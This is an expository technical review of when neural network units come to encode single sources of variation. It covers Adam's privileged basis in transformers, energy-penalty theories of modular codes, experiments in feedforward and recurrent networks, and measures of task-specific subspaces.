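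Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its steps depend on the coordinates. Suppose the first gradient on two weights is $(1,0)$. Adam moves the first weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ and doesn't move the second. If we rotate the problem by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes $(0.71,0.71)$ and Adam moves both weights by about $\eta$, a step 1.41 times as long. Plain gradient descent would take the same step, rotated. Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that any optimizer that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry separately breaks this kind of rotational symmetry. Muon, an optimizer that processes each gradient matrix as a whole, preserves it.

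The same problem arises inside attention heads, whose scores depend on the query and key weights only through their product. Singh started transformers from copies that differed only by a rotation within each head, which left the product unchanged. Under gradient descent, the copies remained equivalent. Under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56 percent. (Llama's rotary position embeddings turn fixed pairs of query and key coordinates, which reduces this symmetry but doesn't affect values.)

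Direct comparisons support the view that Adam causes the extreme values. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimizer RMSProp and about 3 with gradient descent. They also designed a version of Adam that processes gradients in randomly rotated coordinates, which removed the extreme values without making the model worse.

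Adam is not the only cause of extreme values in larger models. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 1.4 billion parameters after training on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 when Muon trained everything except the embeddings. It fell to 0.04 only when each normalization also had a single gain and learned matrices next to the embeddings spread large values over the coordinates. Separate gains and Adam-trained embeddings can evidently sustain extreme values even when Muon trains the rest of the model.

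### A privileged basis is not a modular code

These results show that the stream can have a privileged basis, but high kurtosis is weak evidence of how many sources a coordinate carries. If one coordinate dominates a token's vector, kurtosis is about equal to the number of coordinates, even if the large value never changes and so carries no information. Conversely, if every coordinate carried one source and the sources followed bell curves of equal width, kurtosis would be 3, and the measure would fail to detect a perfectly modular code.

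The largest activations seem to carry little information about content. Sun and colleagues found that they occur at only a few tokens, usually in the same few coordinates, and keep almost fixed proportions to one another. After normalization they produce a nearly constant vector, which the network can use like a learned parameter. McClendon and colleagues found that chance determines which coordinates are involved. Three versions of a 410-million-parameter model, trained from different random seeds, had none of their top three coordinates in common. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the coordinates with extreme values are artefacts of the optimizer and don't represent any feature of the text.

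de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, looked beyond extreme values. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, and measured the correlations again on sentences that they had held out. Across 12 pairs of models, the average was 0.27 in the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in every pair. It was near zero before training and grew as training went on.

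The models' own coordinates also matched linguistic features, such as grammatical correctness and the pleasantness of a word's meaning, better than randomly rotated ones did. But the best rotation de Varda and colleagues found matched them much better, for every model and every kind of feature. If each of these features had its own coordinate in the stream, no rotation could have improved the match so much.

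Other recent results come closer to the original picture of arbitrary coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tried to reuse a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activity down into features, on a second model with the same architecture. The autoencoder failed until a fitted rotation aligned the two streams, and then it reconstructed 85 to 99 percent of the variance in Pythia-70m. The fitted rotations looked like uniformly random ones. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) inserted fixed rotations halfway through the stream of small transformers, and 25 training runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. These findings are compatible with the small difference that de Varda and colleagues measured, because a rotation can look random overall while the coordinates retain a slight tendency.

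A preference for particular coordinates can even favor mixing. In the earlier calculation with rectified pairs, an absolute-value penalty was lowest when two uniform sources were thoroughly mixed, although that penalty depends on the choice of coordinates just as much as a squared penalty on nonnegative units does. To produce single-source units, training has to penalize mixed units more than single-source ones, and no one has shown that Adam does this.

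### What remains for the feedforward hidden units

The hidden units of the feedforward layers are the best candidates for the theory. Rotating the stream leaves them unchanged, and the activation function is applied to each one separately. The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ reads them linearly into the stream, and Whittington and colleagues suggest that their theory could apply to any layer with a linear readout. With ReLU, the units' activities also can't be negative, whereas with GELU or gated units they can. De Varda and colleagues propose that the stream's slight preference may come from these units, because a coordinate that receives most of its input from a few hidden units could respond similarly to them.

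In the theory, the readout has to recover every source from the hidden layer, so the hidden layer can't lose any of them. A transformer layer also has a linear readout, but the residual connection carries the old vector past the layer, so the layer only has to compute an update. Suppose the stream already represents an object's size and position, and a later layer has to compute whether the object is both large and on the left. A mixed hidden unit that responds to this combination can add the answer to the stream. The layer doesn't need single-source units for size and position because the stream still has both.

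Normalization also affects the range condition. If two sources make up the whole stream and the normalized vector is equally likely to point in any direction, its values lie on a circle, so the two sources can never be extreme together. The ellipse in Dorrell and colleagues' test is that circle, and the two sides of their inequality are equal for every mixed unit. Single-source and mixed codes would therefore score equally, even with nonnegative affine units and a penalty on activity. This calculation is not from the papers, and it describes an extreme case. In a wide stream, other features can take up the remaining length, and several sources can reach their extremes at once if each is a small part of the vector.

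The stream may also represent more features than it has coordinates, which brings back the earlier problem of overlapping input directions.

The activity penalty is also missing, and adding one would not fully restore the theory's objective. In a bias-free ReLU transformer, multiplying the embeddings, the attention output matrices and every feedforward $W_{\text{in}}$ by 0.1 would shrink the hidden activities and the stream to a tenth of their size, while normalization would keep the predictions the same. The activity energy of the hidden units would fall to a hundredth of its original value without any increase in the output weights. Shrinking every code equally does not change which one has the lowest energy, but the penalty would need a separate constraint on scale to have a lasting effect.

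## Do single-source units appear in trained feedforward networks?

Single-source units do appear, but nearly all the clear examples come from networks whose training loss explicitly penalizes activity. Whittington et al. and Dorrell et al. ran most of these experiments and score layers in similar ways. For each unit, they estimate how much information its activity carries about each source, then divide the largest amount by the total. They average this over the units and rescale the result so that 1 means every unit carries information about only one source and 0 means every unit carries equal information about all of them. With two sources, a layer scores 0.8 if 90 percent of each unit's information is about one source.

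A unit that responds only to size also carries some information about anything correlated with size. Dorrell and colleagues therefore refine the score for correlated sources by measuring how much information a unit's activity adds about each source when all the other sources are already known. Neither the original score nor the refined one detects clipping. A unit with a raised bias, $s+1$, and a clipped unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, both count as single-source, so a layer can score high whether or not it is affine.

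### Six independent sources

Whittington and colleagues used a supervised task with six independent sources, each uniform between 0 and 1. A random orthogonal matrix mixed the sources into six inputs, and the network had to produce six outputs, each a random linear combination of the sources. The training loss added three penalties to the squared error: 0.001 times the squared activity, 0.0001 times the squared weights, and 2 times any negative activity. They trained each network from five random seeds.

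The shallow network had 188 hidden units and no activation function. With all three penalties, its units split into groups, one for each source. Removing any one penalty led to mixed units. The network's code is affine, so the experiment tests the theory directly. The test is also fairly demanding, because Theorem 2 assumes that the sources enter the decoded data along orthogonal directions, while six random directions in six dimensions overlap considerably, with a typical dot product of about 0.4 at unit length.

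The result conflicts with some of the paper's own wording. In their abstract, Whittington and colleagues call for energy efficiency in both activity and weights. But at the start of their simulations section and again in their conclusion, they describe it as minimizing either activity energy or weight energy, and the corrected version keeps this description. Their shallow network needed both penalties, as the theory predicts, because the activity penalty distinguishes a modular code from its rotations and the weight penalty keeps the activities from shrinking towards zero.

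In this task, encouraging sparsity with an absolute-value penalty on either activity or weights failed to separate the sources. The activity penalty did work in an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) that learned six categories from a single example of each. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an absolute-value penalty favored single-source units for sparse sources but not for uniform ones.

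The deep network had five hidden layers of 180 to 188 ReLU units, and every layer separated the sources on the same data. Whittington and colleagues then cubed each input, so that the network had to undo a nonlinear distortion before it could compute the outputs. With the cubed inputs, the early layers mixed the sources and only the later ones separated them. They conjecture that the penalties push every layer to be as linear in the sources and as modular as its task allows. This task favors mixing in the early layers because each input is the cube of a blend of sources, so a unit that helps to undo one cube responds to a blend, however specialized it is.

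Their autoencoders gave similar results. A linear autoencoder compressed 50 measurements of six sources into 10 latent units (the units in its narrowest layer) and separated the sources only with all the penalties. A nonlinear autoencoder with three hidden layers on each side did the same on data generated by a random ReLU network.

They also trained variational autoencoders on images of simple three-dimensional scenes. These models add separate noise to each latent unit, and their standard loss penalizes latent activity. Adding a ReLU to the latent units improved the separation of the six sources, and penalizing the decoder's weights more heavily improved it further. Because of the separate noise, these models already treat latent units individually, so the improvement is weaker evidence for the theory than the ablations in the linear network.

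### Removing combinations of sources

Dorrell and colleagues tested whether range matters more than independence outside the affine setting. In their simplest task, each image has 81 pixels, divided into nine regions of nine, and exactly one pixel is on. The network outputs which region contains that pixel ("where") and the pixel's position in the region ("what"), each as a number from 1 to 9. The network has 25 ReLU hidden units, and its loss includes a penalty of 0.01 on squared activity and on the squared weights into and out of the hidden layer.

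When the training data contained all 81 combinations, the hidden units separated into a "what" group and a "where" group. In a control network without the ReLU and the penalties, individual units responded to both sources. Because the control removed the ReLU and the penalties together, it doesn't show which of them mattered. The separation also appeared when the images contained letter-like shapes of five pixels, and when the network had a separate output for each value of each source.

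The grid of combinations has four corners, where both sources take extreme values. Removing a single corner point left the code modular, but removing more points from that corner produced mixed units. Removing points along the diagonals did not produce mixed units, even when this removed one point from each corner. Duplicating points along the diagonal correlates the sources but keeps every combination in the data. This caused less mixing than removing a corner at the same level of statistical dependence.

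These trends match the theory, but the number of missing points at which mixing begins probably does not. For a 9-by-9 grid, the affine inequality gives a modular optimum when a triangle of six points is missing from one corner and a mixed optimum when a triangle of ten is missing (this calculation is not from the paper). Dorrell and colleagues describe mixed units appearing once more than one point is missing. A ReLU network with imperfect decoding need not follow the affine threshold, so the theory seems more reliable here about which data points matter than about how many must be missing before units mix.

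Two autoencoders showed the same trends. In the first, a network with ReLU hidden layers encoded three sources, each between 0 and 1, in six latent units, with explicit penalties on negative activity, squared activity and squared weights. Independent sources gave modular latents. Removing data from the corners of the source range caused far more mixing than removing central data or adding correlations that preserved the range. The theorems don't cover this experiment because the decoder was nonlinear, even if the latent code is affine.

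The second autoencoder learned from 12,288 Isaac3D images that varied in six sources, such as the position of an object. Each of its 12 latent units could take only 10 values, and training used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1. Removing corners of the source distribution was again the most damaging change. The experiment extends the range principle to units restricted to a few values, but it doesn't test whether a ReLU supplies the constraint in the theory, because the latent layer had neither a ReLU nor an activity penalty.

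### Noise that grows with activity

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) obtained modular networks by adding random noise to each hidden unit during training. The noise had a variance proportional to $|z|^\alpha$, where $z$ is the unit's activity. Their network had three hidden layers of 32 leaky ReLU units and received four independent inputs between −2 and 2. Each output was a different nonlinear function of one input.

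They looked for modularity by grouping units with similar input weights and counting the groups, instead of measuring what each unit encodes. The network had no clear groups when the noise had constant size ($\alpha=0$), but it had four, one for each input, when the noise grew with activity ($\alpha=1$ or $2$). The first hidden layer receives the sources directly, so connections of this kind also make its units single-source.

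For $\alpha=2$, the noise adds an expected error proportional to the sum of the units' mean squared activities, each weighted by the unit's squared output weights. Dropout with a linear readout adds an error proportional to the same sum. Qian and colleagues found that penalizing this sum produced modular connections without any noise, as did silencing 5 percent of the units at random. An unweighted penalty on squared activity also worked, but it left some units permanently inactive. The weighted penalty avoids this because a unit with small output weights is barely penalized and can become active again.

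A penalty on squared weights alone did not produce modular connections. Constant noise did not either, because it has the same effect as a squared penalty on the output weights. These comparisons support the earlier argument that ordinary weight decay lacks the term that distinguishes a modular code from its rotations, and that dropout can partly substitute for that term.

The activation function is more surprising, because a leaky ReLU can be negative, so nonnegativity is not strictly necessary. Single-source units probably appear anyway because the outputs are nonlinear functions of single inputs. A layer can produce a bend in $f_1(x_1)$ with a unit whose slope changes at one value of $x_1$. In a mixed unit, the location of that change also depends on $x_2$, and other units have to cancel the unwanted part. Mixed and single-source pairs do equally well when the task is only to recover the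 sources, but this task favors single-source units. Tanh and sigmoid units gave less modular connections under the same penalty, and a linear network without biases gave no modular connections under multiplicative noise.

When the task required mixing, the network mixed channels only in the layers where it was necessary. Qian and colleagues rotated two of the four inputs into each other by 45 degrees before applying the nonlinear functions. The first layer then had three groups of connections, one of which combined those two inputs, and the later layers had four. When they rotated two of the outputs instead, the network kept all four channels separate until its last layer. The mixed early layers in the cubed-input experiment of Whittington and colleagues fit this pattern.

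Modular connections also required a lot of data, and in the experiments the amount grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, a network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the input has no effect, and the number of examples needed also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The range theorems do not include this data requirement, because they describe the best code for a given data set, not how much data a network needs to find it.

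### Why do ReLU layers separate sources?

The theorems do not cover a layer that clips negative inputs to zero, and in the counterexample, pairs of rectified units that mixed sources used exactly as much activity as single-source pairs. Yet the ReLU networks in both papers separated their sources, even when the outputs were linear in the sources. Neither paper explains why, and the calculations below are not from the papers.

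Perhaps the ReLU units simply stay on. If no unit clips on the training data, the layer is affine and the usual bias argument applies. The penalties chosen by Whittington and colleagues make this plausible. For a source that is uniform between 0 and 1, compare a unit that copies the source with a rectified pair that splits it at 1/2:

| Code for one source | Activity energy | Squared input weights | Squared readout weights |
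|---|---|---|---|
| A single unit, $s$ | 0.333 | 1 | 1 |
| A rectified pair, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pm(s-\tfrac12))$ | 0.083 | 2 | 2 |

With each code at its best scale, the single unit has the lower total penalty if the coefficient on weight energy is more than 1/18 (about 0.056) of the coefficient on activity energy. For sources between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide, the cutoff was 2/9. The experiment used coefficients of 0.0001 for weight energy and 0.001 for activity energy, a ratio of 0.1 if the activity penalty is an average over examples. This is above the 1/18 cutoff, so unclipped single-source units would have a lower total penalty than any rotation of the rectified pairs. The calculation describes one hidden layer that recovers the sources, so it supports this explanation for the five-layer network but doesn't establish it. Counting how often each hidden unit outputs zero would test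 the explanation directly, but neither group reports such a count.

A different mechanism favors single-source units in the what-where network. Each image has only one pixel on, so the weights from that pixel and the biases determine the hidden activities. The layer can produce any nonnegative code, and if the biases are free, the smallest possible input-weight energy is 81 times the total variance of the units. Single-source and mixed rectified pairs have the same mean squared activity, but for these sources the mixed pairs have a lower mean and therefore a higher variance, so their minimum input-weight energy is higher.

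It is unclear from the published loss whether the activity penalty is averaged or summed over the images, so the table gives the total penalty on activity and weights for both cases. Each code is used at its best scale, and penalties are relative to that of the single-source code with raised biases, which is set to 1.

| Code for "what" and "where" | Activity averaged over images | Activity summed over images |
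|---|---|---|
| Single-source units with raised biases | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixed units with raised biases, rotated by 45 degrees | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Single-source rectified pairs | 1.11 | 0.86 |
| Mixed rectified pairs, rotated by 45 degrees | 1.15 | 0.87 |

A single-source code has the lowest penalty in both columns, whether or not its units clip. But the margin is only about 1 percent and the comparison covers just four codes, so a different nonlinear code could have a lower penalty.

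Measuring the sources from zero is a less convincing explanation. Both groups' stated penalties cover weight matrices and activities but not biases, so shifting a source changes the biases of the best code without changing its penalty. A source between 0 and 1 can pass through a ReLU without a bias, but this could favor unclipped units only by affecting the course of training.

Limited width can't explain the supervised results either. Six sources need 12 units for a full set of rectified pairs, and Whittington and colleagues used at least 180 in every layer. The what-where network needs four units and has 25. Width may matter in the autoencoders with 10 latent units for six sources, two short of the 12 needed for six pairs.

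The path of training could still help explain the single-source units, because gradient descent might reach one of several equally good codes more easily than another. It is probably not enough on its own, since the control networks without penalties had mixed units. One could test its contribution by starting a penalized network from mixed rectified pairs and checking whether training leaves them in place.

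### Training without an activity penalty

On some tasks, ordinary training can make units specialize. In the simplified clustered task of Abedsoltan and colleagues, training initially moves each unit's direction in a way that increases the correlation between the unit's response and the target. They prove that any balance point at which a unit combines several clusters with positive weights is unstable, so a small disturbance can push the unit away from it. The proof is about clusters of inputs, so it doesn't cover independent sources that are all present at once.

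Linear targets do less to make units differ. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (2026) tracked 8,000 hidden units in a network that learned to output one of its inputs. The units barely specialized, because the gradient did not amplify some directions more than others and all the units developed in the same way. The six-source task also had linear targets, which is another reason to doubt that the path of training alone separated its sources.

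Even when a ReLU network learns a single feature, some units can learn it while others become redundant. Scaling up a unit's input weights and scaling down its output weights by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes how fast the unit turns towards a feature relative to how fast its contribution grows. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) derives these speeds exactly and uses them to explain which units learn the target feature. This split between useful and redundant units doesn't by itself assign different sources to different units.

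Other work finds structure in directions of activity space without requiring it in single units. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied two yes-or-no concepts, such as shape and color. They compared the direction that separates squares from circles among red objects with the corresponding direction among blue objects. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the network represents shape in the same way for both colors. For a two-layer linear network with a penalty on the readout weights only, they proved that this similarity approaches

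$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

Here $\nu_x$ is the strength of the interaction between shape and color in the inputs, relative to the strength of shape itself, and $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the targets. The final similarity is about 0.82 if $\nu_x=0.25$ and $\nu_y=0.04$, and it is 1 if either ratio is zero. The usual labels have a separate output for each concept, which makes $\nu_y$ zero.

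Yang and colleagues extended the analysis to infinitely wide nonlinear networks. Networks with the sigmoid-shaped error function roughly follow the linear theory, while in ReLU networks the result depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. With both functions, the directions are less parallel after the activation function is applied than before. Rotating a layer's activities leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so the similarity can be 1 even when the layer is full of mixed units.

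*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) makes the same distinction for networks that perform several tasks, where separate computations can occupy separate subspaces that do not line up with the units. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi found that specialized groups of units emerged without any built-in separation between groups, but only when the input was low-dimensional and the task was complex, for example because the correct response depended on context. They also found modularity in the form of orthogonal subspaces, without specialized units. Input dimension plausibly matters because a high-dimensional input already contains many combinations of the variables, so a linear readout can solve the task without specialized groups. Even the specialized groups need not consist of single-source units, because a group that specializes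 in one context can still mix the sources within that context.

An architectural constraint can produce single-source units without any penalty on activity. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) divided a network's last hidden layer into groups. In each group, the most strongly driven unit outputs 1 and the others output 0, so every code has the same activity energy. The sources were categories, such as the shape or color of an object, and the network learned many tasks at once through a shared linear readout.

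They proved that each group represents one source and each unit one category if the groups match the sources in number and size, all combinations of categories occur, and the network perfectly solves a sufficiently varied set of tasks. The result requires the linear readout. For example, with two yes-or-no sources, one group could represent the second source and the other whether the two sources are equal. Together the groups identify both sources, but no weighted sum of their units recovers the first source, so this code cannot solve all the tasks.

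Such a code must be modular, but training did not always find one. With five sources of five categories each and 30 tasks, three of five training runs solved the tasks perfectly, all with the predicted code. With groups larger than necessary and 50 tasks, four of five runs succeeded, although several units could share a category. After Gutheil and colleagues added an absolute-value penalty on the readout weights, three of five runs on images of colored shapes produced a fully single-source code. The other two represented 26 and 28 of the 29 categories correctly.

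In the first setup, the theory guarantees a modular code with 25 suitable tasks, one for each category. In some runs 20 tasks were enough, but with fewer than 20, training did not reach a perfect solution. When Gutheil and colleagues replaced the hard competition with softmax, the smooth version that transformers use in their attention layers, the groups often had no clear winner and the units did not settle on single categories.

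## Do single-source units appear in trained recurrent networks?

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time, and its activities at each step depend partly on those at the step before. In the simplest version,

$$z(t+1)=f\big(W_{\text{rec}}\,z(t)+W_{\text{in}}\,u(t)+b\big)$$

where $u(t)$ is the input at step $t$, $f$ is the activation function and the recurrent weights $W_{\text{rec}}$ connect the units to one another. A linear readout turns $z(t)$ into an output. Because activity carries over from step to step, the network can represent things that are missing from its current input, such as a direction that appeared two seconds earlier.

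A source can be anything the network must track, such as a remembered stimulus, an animal's position or the phase of an oscillation. Each time step counts as a data point, so the range condition depends on which combinations of source values ever occur at the same time step.

Single-source units appear in recurrent networks trained with explicit penalties on activity and weights. The best-known results from networks with weak penalties or none are about units that specialize in tasks, which is a different property.

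### Pairs of frequencies

Dorrell and colleagues first studied linear recurrent networks, in which $f$ leaves its input unchanged. The networks had to output two cosine waves of different frequencies while keeping every unit's activity nonnegative. A cosine's current value does not determine its next one, because a wave at zero may be rising or falling. The network must therefore also represent the matching sine, so each frequency is a source with two coordinates. A single-source unit oscillates at only one of the two frequencies.

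The objective penalizes squared activity, squared recurrent weights and squared readout weights. Each frequency adds at least 2 to the squared recurrent weights, regardless of the size of the activities, because the weights must rotate its two coordinates at every step. A heavy enough penalty on these weights removes any frequency that the output doesn't need. Both weight penalties are lowest when the frequencies occupy orthogonal directions, which is possible even with mixed units. As in the feedforward theory, activity energy then determines whether the units mix.

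A unit that adds a slow wave of amplitude 1 to a faster wave of amplitude 0.25 needs a bias that offsets the lowest value of the sum. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves drift through every combination of phases and eventually reach their lowest points almost together, so the sum comes arbitrarily close to −1.25. If the fast frequency is exactly twice the slow one, the fast wave can peak every time the slow wave is at its lowest, and the sum then never falls below −0.75. With a ratio of 3/2, the slow wave has two troughs before the pattern repeats, and the fast wave takes opposite values at them. If the fast wave peaks at one trough, it is at its lowest at the other, and the sum falls to −1.25 there.

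The table gives the squared bias of this mixed unit at the most favorable phase. Two single-source units carrying the same waves have squared biases totaling 1.06.

| Ratio of the frequencies | Squared bias of the mixed unit | Units in the best linear code | Status of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole number, such as 2 | 0.56 | Some mixed | Proved |
| Another fraction, such as 3/2 | 1.13 | Single-source | Observed, and proved only for waves that peak together at time zero |
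| Irrational | 1.56 | Single-source | Proved |

The squared biases are not from the paper. Its proof for whole-number ratios uses phases at which mixing saves nothing, but the conclusion holds with phases like the one used here. The proofs also assume an infinitely long run and a large penalty on recurrent weights. In a finite run, a ratio close to a whole number also leads to mixing, because the waves don't have time to drift out of step.

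To check these predictions, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear networks with 16 units and measured how strongly each unit oscillated at each frequency. The loss gave output error a weight of 1, squared activity 0.5, squared weights 0.02 and negative activity 5. Each unit oscillated at a single frequency when the ratio of the two frequencies was irrational or a non-integer fraction, but units mixed the frequencies when one was twice the other.

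They also trained ReLU networks with 16 units on a harder task. The input contained two trains of pulses, and the outputs were two waves whose frequencies were the sum and the difference of the pulse frequencies. Producing these waves amounts to multiplying oscillations, which a linear network can't do. The loss again penalized activity and weights, and the ReLU kept the activities nonnegative. The three kinds of frequency ratio, now taken between the two output frequencies, had the same effects as before, although no theorem covers this case.

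In the ReLU result, single-source and mixed rectified pairs tie at every data point, so missing combinations of phases would not favor either kind. The trained networks were sensitive to missing combinations, which suggests that many of their units stay above zero and avoid clipping, as the affine theory assumes.

### Learning from another network

Pure frequencies are unusually regular, so Dorrell and colleagues also generated data with a second recurrent network, a teacher with two tanh units whose activities served as the sources. For each experiment, they chose a joint distribution for these two activities and searched for inputs to the teacher that produced it. A student network with 64 ReLU units learned to reproduce the teacher's outputs, again with penalties on activity and weights.

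The teacher's outputs were a rotation of its two activities, so the student could find which directions were the sources only from the shape of the distribution. When the two activities were independent and filled a square, the student's units were largely single-source.

There were three ways of making the sources dependent:

- **Removing corners of the square** reduced modularity the most.
- **Making the corners sparser** also reduced it, but more slowly.
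- **Correlating the sources while keeping the corners** left it largely intact.

The gradual loss of modularity with sparser corners fits the earlier finding that a network can ignore rare combinations when errors are allowed.

### Position and reward

Dorrell and colleagues also trained linear recurrent networks to track an animal's position and its displacement from a reward as it moved through many rooms. In some rooms the reward was at a random place, and in the others it was at one of two fixed places. The networks used separate units for position and displacement as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, even if most did not. When every room had fixed rewards, some combinations of position and displacement never occurred, and the units mixed the two variables.

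This pattern may explain two recordings of grid cells that seem to conflict. In one study, rewards stayed at fixed places for a whole day, and the cells' firing patterns warped towards them. In the other, the animals sometimes searched for randomly placed rewards, and the cells continued to encode position alone. The comparison with the networks is qualitative, since the networks were linear and the researchers chose the penalties.

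Another of their linear networks tracked its displacement from three objects. The objects' positions were correlated, but all combinations were possible, and each unit encoded only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have classified the units for the third as mixed, because those units' activity correlated with the positions of the other two. A unit that appears mixed may therefore encode a single source that the experimenter has not measured.

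### Networks trained on many tasks

In 2019, neuroscientists trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks taken from animal experiments. For example, the Go task requires responding in the direction of a stimulus, the Anti task requires responding in the opposite direction, and a group of decision tasks requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. An extra set of inputs indicated which task to perform. The main networks used the softplus activation function, whose output is always positive.

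The study measured each unit's task variance, which is how much the unit's activity varies across the stimuli in a given task. The units of a typical network formed about 15 clusters, each active in a particular group of tasks. Silencing one cluster impaired performance on the tasks in its group and left performance on most other tasks intact.

They then varied the training setup in 256 ways. More than 80 percent of the networks with softplus or ReLU had more than five clusters, while about 80 percent of those with tanh or rectified tanh had two, the lowest number the method allowed. (Rectified tanh replaces the negative values of tanh with zero.) The activation function made more difference than anything else they varied, including absolute-value penalties on weights and activity. Each penalty had four strengths, including zero, so clusters don't seem to depend on a penalty on activity.

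The comparison is imperfect because the tanh results all come from networks with gates that control how quickly each unit changes. None of the plain recurrent networks with tanh learned all 20 tasks.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) asked what the clusters compute. They trained networks of 128 or 256 units on 15 similar tasks, with squared penalties on activity and weights. Both penalties had a coefficient of $10^{-6}$, the highest value that kept accuracy above 80 percent on every task.

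Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same while the input is constant. For example, a network can store a direction using a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. Tasks with similar requirements used the same arrangement of fixed points, which they call a dynamical motif. Several tasks that required memory for a direction shared one ring, while two tasks that required memory for a category shared two separate points. Networks nearly ten times larger also shared motifs across tasks, so a shortage of units probably doesn't explain the sharing.

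In softplus networks, particular clusters of units implemented these motifs. Silencing the cluster for delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delay. It disrupted the fixed points of the response period but did not move those of the stimulus period much.

Driscoll and colleagues also compared the activation functions softplus, rectified tanh and tanh. With the two nonnegative functions, most units had low variance in most parts of most tasks. With tanh, units participated more broadly, but tasks with similar computations still produced similar patterns of variance. They concluded that tanh networks contain the same clusters, but in directions in activity space that don't align with individual units.

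Their explanation is close to the modularity theory. Motifs that could interfere with each other need orthogonal subspaces, and if activities are positive and the loss penalizes activity, the best subspaces line up with the units. But the activity penalty in these networks was very small, and the 2019 networks formed clusters without one, so energy costs may contribute little to the result.

### Specializing in a task is different from encoding one source

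To compare two tasks, the 2019 experiments used the fractional task variance of each unit,

$$\frac{V_A-V_B}{V_A+V_B}$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the unit's variances in tasks A and B. The value is 1 if the unit varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both.

A unit with a value of 1 responds to the stimulus in one task but not in the other, so its activity depends on both the stimulus and the task. If the task counts as a source, this perfectly specialized unit is mixed. A unit that encodes the direction of a stimulus in the same way in both tasks depends on only one source, but its value is near 0, so it counts as unspecialized.

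We could instead treat the stimulus in each task as a separate source. Only one task is active at a time, so these sources resemble features that never occur together. The theory predicts separate units for such features if the objective penalizes activity and readout weights. Even then, a unit that specializes in a decision task could mix that task's variables, such as the directions and strengths of the two stimuli. Task variance can't detect this mixing because it measures only how much a unit varies.

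### Units, rotations and linear maps

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) revisited the tanh networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, which distinguishes three levels of modularity. Each level allows a different kind of matrix $Q$ to transform the activities before dividing them into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder:

- **Unit level:** $Q$ only reorders the units, so each unit belongs entirely to one part.
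- **Orthogonal level:** $Q$ can rotate the activity space, so the parts are orthogonal subspaces and a unit can contribute to several of them.
- **Linear level:** $Q$ can be any invertible matrix that does not stretch some directions too much more than others, so the subspaces need not be orthogonal.

Every reordering is a rotation or reflection, and every rotation or reflection is invertible, so each level includes the previous one. A network that separates tasks at the orthogonal or linear level but not at the unit level has subspace modularity without specialized units.

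The method trains $Q$ together with linear readouts, so that each part contains enough information to produce the outputs for its task. The test then runs the network on new trials while setting one part to zero at every time step. If the tasks use separate parts, removing either part should lower accuracy only on its own task, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation.

Saha and colleagues measure it with a dissociation score:

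$$\max\Big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}},\Delta_B^{\text{sel}})-\max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}},\Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\;0\Big)$$

The selective drops $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ are the losses of accuracy on the intended tasks, and the collateral drops $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ are the losses on the other task. Suppose removing part A lowers accuracy by 0.70 on task A and 0.10 on task B, while removing part B lowers it by 0.60 on task B and 0.05 on task A. The score is the smaller selective drop minus the larger collateral drop, or $0.60 - 0.10 = 0.50$. A score of 1 means a perfect dissociation, and the score is 0 whenever the larger collateral drop is at least as large as the smaller selective drop.

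They trained networks of 256 units on 11 of the tasks, using either softplus or tanh. The loss they describe contains only the output error, with no penalty on activity or weights. Both kinds of network were more than 95 percent accurate on every task. The main comparison is between two tasks that have little computation in common, the Anti task and a decision task called DM1. A unit counts as specialized if its fractional task variance is above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning that its variance is more than three times as large in one task as in the other.

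| Measure, for Anti and DM1 | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized units | 74% | 30% |
| Dissociation score, unit level | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Dissociation score, orthogonal level | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Dissociation score, linear level | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit-level scores come from assigning units to tasks by their fractional task variance. Searching for a better assignment raised the tanh score only to 0.08. Rotations and general linear maps separated the tasks much better, which supports the conclusion that tanh networks have task-specific subspaces that do not line up with their units. General linear maps include every rotation, so the best linear score should be at least as high as the best orthogonal score. In the softplus networks it was slightly lower, so the search does not always find the best subspaces.

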